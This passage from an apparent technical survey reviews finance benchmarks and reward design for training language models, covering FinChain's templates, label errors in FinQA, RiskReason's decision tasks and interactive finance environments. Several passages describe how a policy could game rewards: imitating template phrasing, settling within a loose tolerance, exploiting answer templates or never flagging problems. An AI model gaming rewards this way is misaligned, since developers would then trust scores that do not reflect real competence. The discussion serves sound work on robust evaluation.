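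The lower scores in the AlpacaEval 2 column reflect the same neglect of the request that Yoon and colleagues measured. Asked to work out the best price for a flower shop, one trained policy just repeated the required keywords. The remedy in the last row of the table adds a preference model, which adjusts the reward of any rollout that has earned something from the rule check. The reward rises by 1 if the preference score is above 7, roughly the average, and falls by 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the answer quality but lost about three-quarters of the gain on unseen constraints. The run was also shorter and used eight rollouts per prompt, so the preference model may not be the only cause of that loss.

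Anyone training on FIFE's checkers should therefore withhold whole types of constraint, not only some of the prompts. If a model is trained on constraints that require bullet points and tables, testing it on timestamps and word limits would show whether it has learned to follow types of instruction that were not in its training.

### FinChain and problems made from templates

FinChain solves the shortage of prompts by generating them. It covers 58 topics in 12 areas of finance, with five templates per topic. Each template is a short program that contains the wording of a problem, with gaps for names and numbers, and the formulas for each step. Xie and colleagues drafted the templates with language models, and financial experts reviewed them.

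A compound-interest template might ask how much interest $10,000 earns in three years at 5 per cent. The program computes the final balance, 10,000 × 1.05³ = $11,576.25, and subtracts the deposit to get $1,576.25. The same code produces a correct answer and correct intermediate results for every new set of numbers, with almost no extra work. Changing the numbers prevents a policy from memorising the answers, but it could still memorise the procedures, because there are only 290 templates and even the advanced ones average 3.9 steps, so a fair test would withhold entire topics from training.

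The marking scheme, ChainEval, suits evaluation better than training. It pairs the steps of a response with the template's steps, in order. A pair earns credit only if the two results agree within 5 per cent, and the credit depends on how similar the two steps are in meaning, as measured by a language model's numerical representation of each sentence. The final score is

0.9 × step agreement + 0.1 × final answer correct

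A response with every number right scores about 0.73 if its steps have an average similarity of 0.7 to the template's. A policy could raise that score by imitating the template's phrasing, without calculating any better. The published results show a small mismatch between ChainEval scores and final-answer accuracy. GPT-5-mini has the highest ChainEval score (67.2), but GPT-4.1, with 65.3, gets more final answers right (84.7 against 80.3 per cent).

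The 5 per cent tolerance is too generous for a reward. Using simple interest instead of compound interest on the $10,000 deposit gives $1,500, which is 4.8 per cent below the right answer, so the checker accepts the mistake that the problem should catch. Xie and colleagues take the figure from auditing, where accountants often treat errors below 5 per cent as immaterial. But auditors use that threshold to decide whether an error would mislead readers of the accounts, which has little to do with whether someone chose the right formula. A policy trained with this tolerance could stop improving once its answers were within 5 per cent, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

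Because the templates compute exact values, a developer can fix both problems by ignoring ChainEval and comparing the final answer with the template's result to the nearest cent. This would lose little information about the reasoning, since calculations this short seldom reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When experts rated 100 responses to 20 of the benchmark problems, their ratings for reasoning and for the final answer had a rank correlation above 0.94.

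The format of a response still affects its score. The test marked 29.0 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's final answers correct, compared with 84.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. R1 writes very long reasoning, and the test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and checked for numbered steps, so many of R1's failures were probably false negatives.

FinChain's problems include all the figures needed to solve them, so they don't teach a model to find figures in a company's accounts. The Mint models' training data came from real filings and did teach this. FinChain's templates also follow US conventions. *RusFinChain* (2026) adapts the method to Russian terminology and rules, and a bank in another country would have to adapt it to its own.

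### FinQA and reference answers that are wrong

Older question sets use real documents, which FinChain lacks. One is FinQA (2021), which served as a test for Fin-PRM. Its labels include the final number and a short arithmetic program that calculates it. A developer can run the program and reward rollouts whose answers match the result.

FinQA is less useful for rewarding intermediate reasoning steps. It predates the practice of having models write out their reasoning, and Xie and colleagues note that nobody has systematically structured or rigorously verified its intermediate steps. Each of its programs also records only one way to calculate the answer. If an analyst averaged two years' assets where the label uses the closing figure, a plain numerical match would mark that answer wrong. Questions about percentages can also be ambiguous. For example, "How much did the margin rise?" can be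 answered in percentage points or as a percentage change.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they look like correct ones. *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, a post in the newsletter theagenticanalyst, reports one analyst's checks of newer financial benchmarks. In FinRetrieval, from the data company Daloopa, 2.2 per cent of the published answers were wrong, mostly because of errors such as transposed digits. In BigFinanceBench, 12 per cent of the public questions had problems. Some reference answers contradicted their own inputs, and in one calculation a fund's managers received more than the fund had earned.

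When labels are used as rewards, errors of analysis like those in BigFinanceBench are more dangerous than typing errors at the same rate. If the stored answer is 1,734 because someone mistyped 1,374, almost no rollout will produce 1,734, so the question is wasted. But if the label comes from a plausible misreading, such as using the wrong year's share count, some rollouts may make the same mistake and earn the reward.

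Before training, a developer can look for incorrect labels by having several strong models answer each question. If the models agree with one another but not with the label, a person should check the label. This method will miss errors that the models share with the annotator.

### RiskReason and wrong decisions after correct calculations

A bank's risk team uses calculations to decide whether to raise an alarm, sell assets or stop a dividend. The tasks in RiskReason, published in November 2026, require both the calculations and the decisions. Its 175 standard tasks cover one or a few mechanisms, and its 30 long tasks link several, so that each result changes the next step.

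In a simple case, a bank has $50 million in liquid assets and expects $45 million to flow out in a crisis. Its liquidity ratio is 50/45, or 111 per cent. If a downgrade makes $8 million of the assets ineligible, the ratio falls to 42/45, or 93 per cent. A model that divides correctly but leaves out the downgrade will wrongly report that the bank has enough liquid assets to cover the outflow.

Yousefi and colleagues tested eleven models, with one attempt at each task. A response passes only if every required field is right.

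| Model | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 44.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3% | 0% |

In some failures, the model did the arithmetic correctly but made the wrong decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview calculated that a borrower's probability of default would be 23.62 per cent under stress, above the 15 per cent limit. It then compared the limit with the unstressed figure of 13.39 per cent and reported no breach. Two GPT-6 models calculated that a bank's core capital was declining but accepted a claim that the bank had strengthened it. In another case, GPT-6 Luna underestimated the bank's exposure but still correctly escalated the case. The researchers selected these cases for review, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

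A reward based only on the share of correct fields, or only on the decision, can give bad responses high scores. One response by DianJin-R1-7B got 24 of 25 fields right, which would score 0.96, but it gave the amount the company could pay out as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million. If only the decision were rewarded, a policy that guesses between "breach" and "no breach" could be right half the time.

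The benchmark's own rule, which passes a response only if every field is correct, avoids these problems but creates others. It fails a response that gets every important figure right but describes an event in unexpected words. Pass rates on the standard tasks were 64.9 per cent for tasks with one to three outputs and 47.1 per cent for those with ten or more, partly because each extra field is another chance to fail. The rule would also give a weak model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct little to learn from, because most groups of eight rollouts would contain no pass.

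Each RiskReason task comes with a graph that links every result to the quantities it depends on. A developer could use this graph to build a better reward, one that gives credit for a decision only if the figures behind it are also right, then adds a little for the remaining fields. Nobody has yet tested such a reward.

Some of the reference answers also need work. Yousefi and colleagues list nine tasks, about 4 per cent of the total, with conventions to clarify or numbers to recheck. One task is to calculate a share's average true range, a measure of how far its price moves in a day. Claude's answer of 50.27 matches a simple average, while the reference of about 50.81 uses a different smoothing method that the task doesn't specify. The researchers kept the original grades and documented the doubts. A model loses only one point on the benchmark for such a mismatch, but training on the task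 would teach it to prefer one convention for no stated reason.

Tasks whose answers have many fields usually give the model a template to fill in, which makes the answer easier to parse but can reveal part of it. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment agents, software derives the template for some tasks from the correct answer. If the template has three slots for breached limits, it reveals that there are three to find. A policy could learn to rely on such hints, which a real client would not supply.

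### Interactive finance environments

All the checks so far are on what the model writes. *The Compliance Gap* points out that following some instructions leaves no trace in the text. If a bank tells an agent to read every file before writing a summary, the summary won't show whether the agent did. An interactive environment gives the agent simulated software to work in and records its actions, so a program can check those too.

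Building these environments takes a lot of expert time. Finch, a benchmark of office finance tasks, needed over 700 hours of expert annotation even with help from language models. In *FinCUABuild*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 576 requests covering 24 kinds of financial work to test whether agents could build the tasks themselves. Each task must include a change after an agent starts working on it, such as an amended filing, a failed tool or a new approval rule.

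The program that grades a finished task stays hidden from the agent. It divides the task into weighted checkpoints, each of which passes only if its result is right and its prerequisites hold:

score = (1 − v) × (sum of the weights of the checkpoints passed)

Here v is 1 if the agent did something forbidden and 0 otherwise. Suppose the checkpoints are finding an invoice (0.2), matching it to an order (0.3) and updating the ledger (0.5). An agent that completes the first two scores 0.5, or 0 if it also pays the invoice without approval. Used as a reward, this formula would give partial credit, but the policy could not gain points by committing a violation. Any valid route to the result counts, as in Microsoft's ThinkingBox.

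Yang and colleagues' system of eleven specialised agents builds tasks automatically. It produced a qualifying task for 31.3 per cent of requests, compared with 1.3 to 8.3 per cent for general-purpose methods using the same model. On 90 held-out requests, its rate fell to 13.3 per cent. To qualify, a task had to pass checks that used a reference solution, a reset and replay, and tests of the grader. One agent fixes the correct outcome before anyone attempts the task, and another tries stale evidence, wrong values and shortcuts. Without this filter, a policy would train mostly on broken tasks. The filter is largely automatic, so a mistake shared by the task and its grader could still get through.

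The benchmark includes three versions of each underlying piece of work, one for each kind of change, and keeps all three on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a policy could train on an invoice task in which a tool fails and then be tested on nearly the same task.

Companies now sell environments of this kind. In August 2026, the start-up Halluminate released Westworld Finance Diligence Bench, a set of 88 problems based on due diligence on a company before its acquisition. Finance professionals wrote and reviewed the problems, which use anonymised data from real private deals. Some take hundreds of steps. The grading combines pass-or-fail checks, checks of separate items and "agentic" verifiers. If the agentic verifiers are language models that inspect the agent's work, they share the weaknesses of other model judges, so anyone buying the environment should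 ask how much of the reward depends on them.

Halluminate has a commercial interest in the results. According to AI Engineer's *Halluminate*, a directory profile, it sells training environments to AI developers and reports paying customers among them. Halluminate can cite low scores on its benchmark as a reason to buy its environments, and higher scores after training as evidence that they work. That evidence would be convincing only if an independent group ran the test on deals unlike any of the training tasks.

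Appen's *Finance RL Tasks & Verifiers*, a catalogue entry from another data vendor, offers 500 tasks, such as sorting invoices and projecting a company's finances. Rule checks compare the results with stored answers, and the buyer can switch rubric scoring on or off. The licence is perpetual but not exclusive, so any competitor can train on the same tasks, which makes them a poor basis for comparing models later.

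The *TidalWave Benchmark Technical Report* (2026) describes mortgage questions about invented applicants, each with a loan application and up to two months of transactions. Its developers avoided real records because they knew of no reliable way to stop someone from re-identifying the people in them, but invented applicants may differ from real ones. An expert also adjusted the cases so that roughly equal numbers had positive and negative answers. This balance is useful in a reward because if nine applications in ten were clean, a policy could earn 90 per cent of the points by never reporting a problem.
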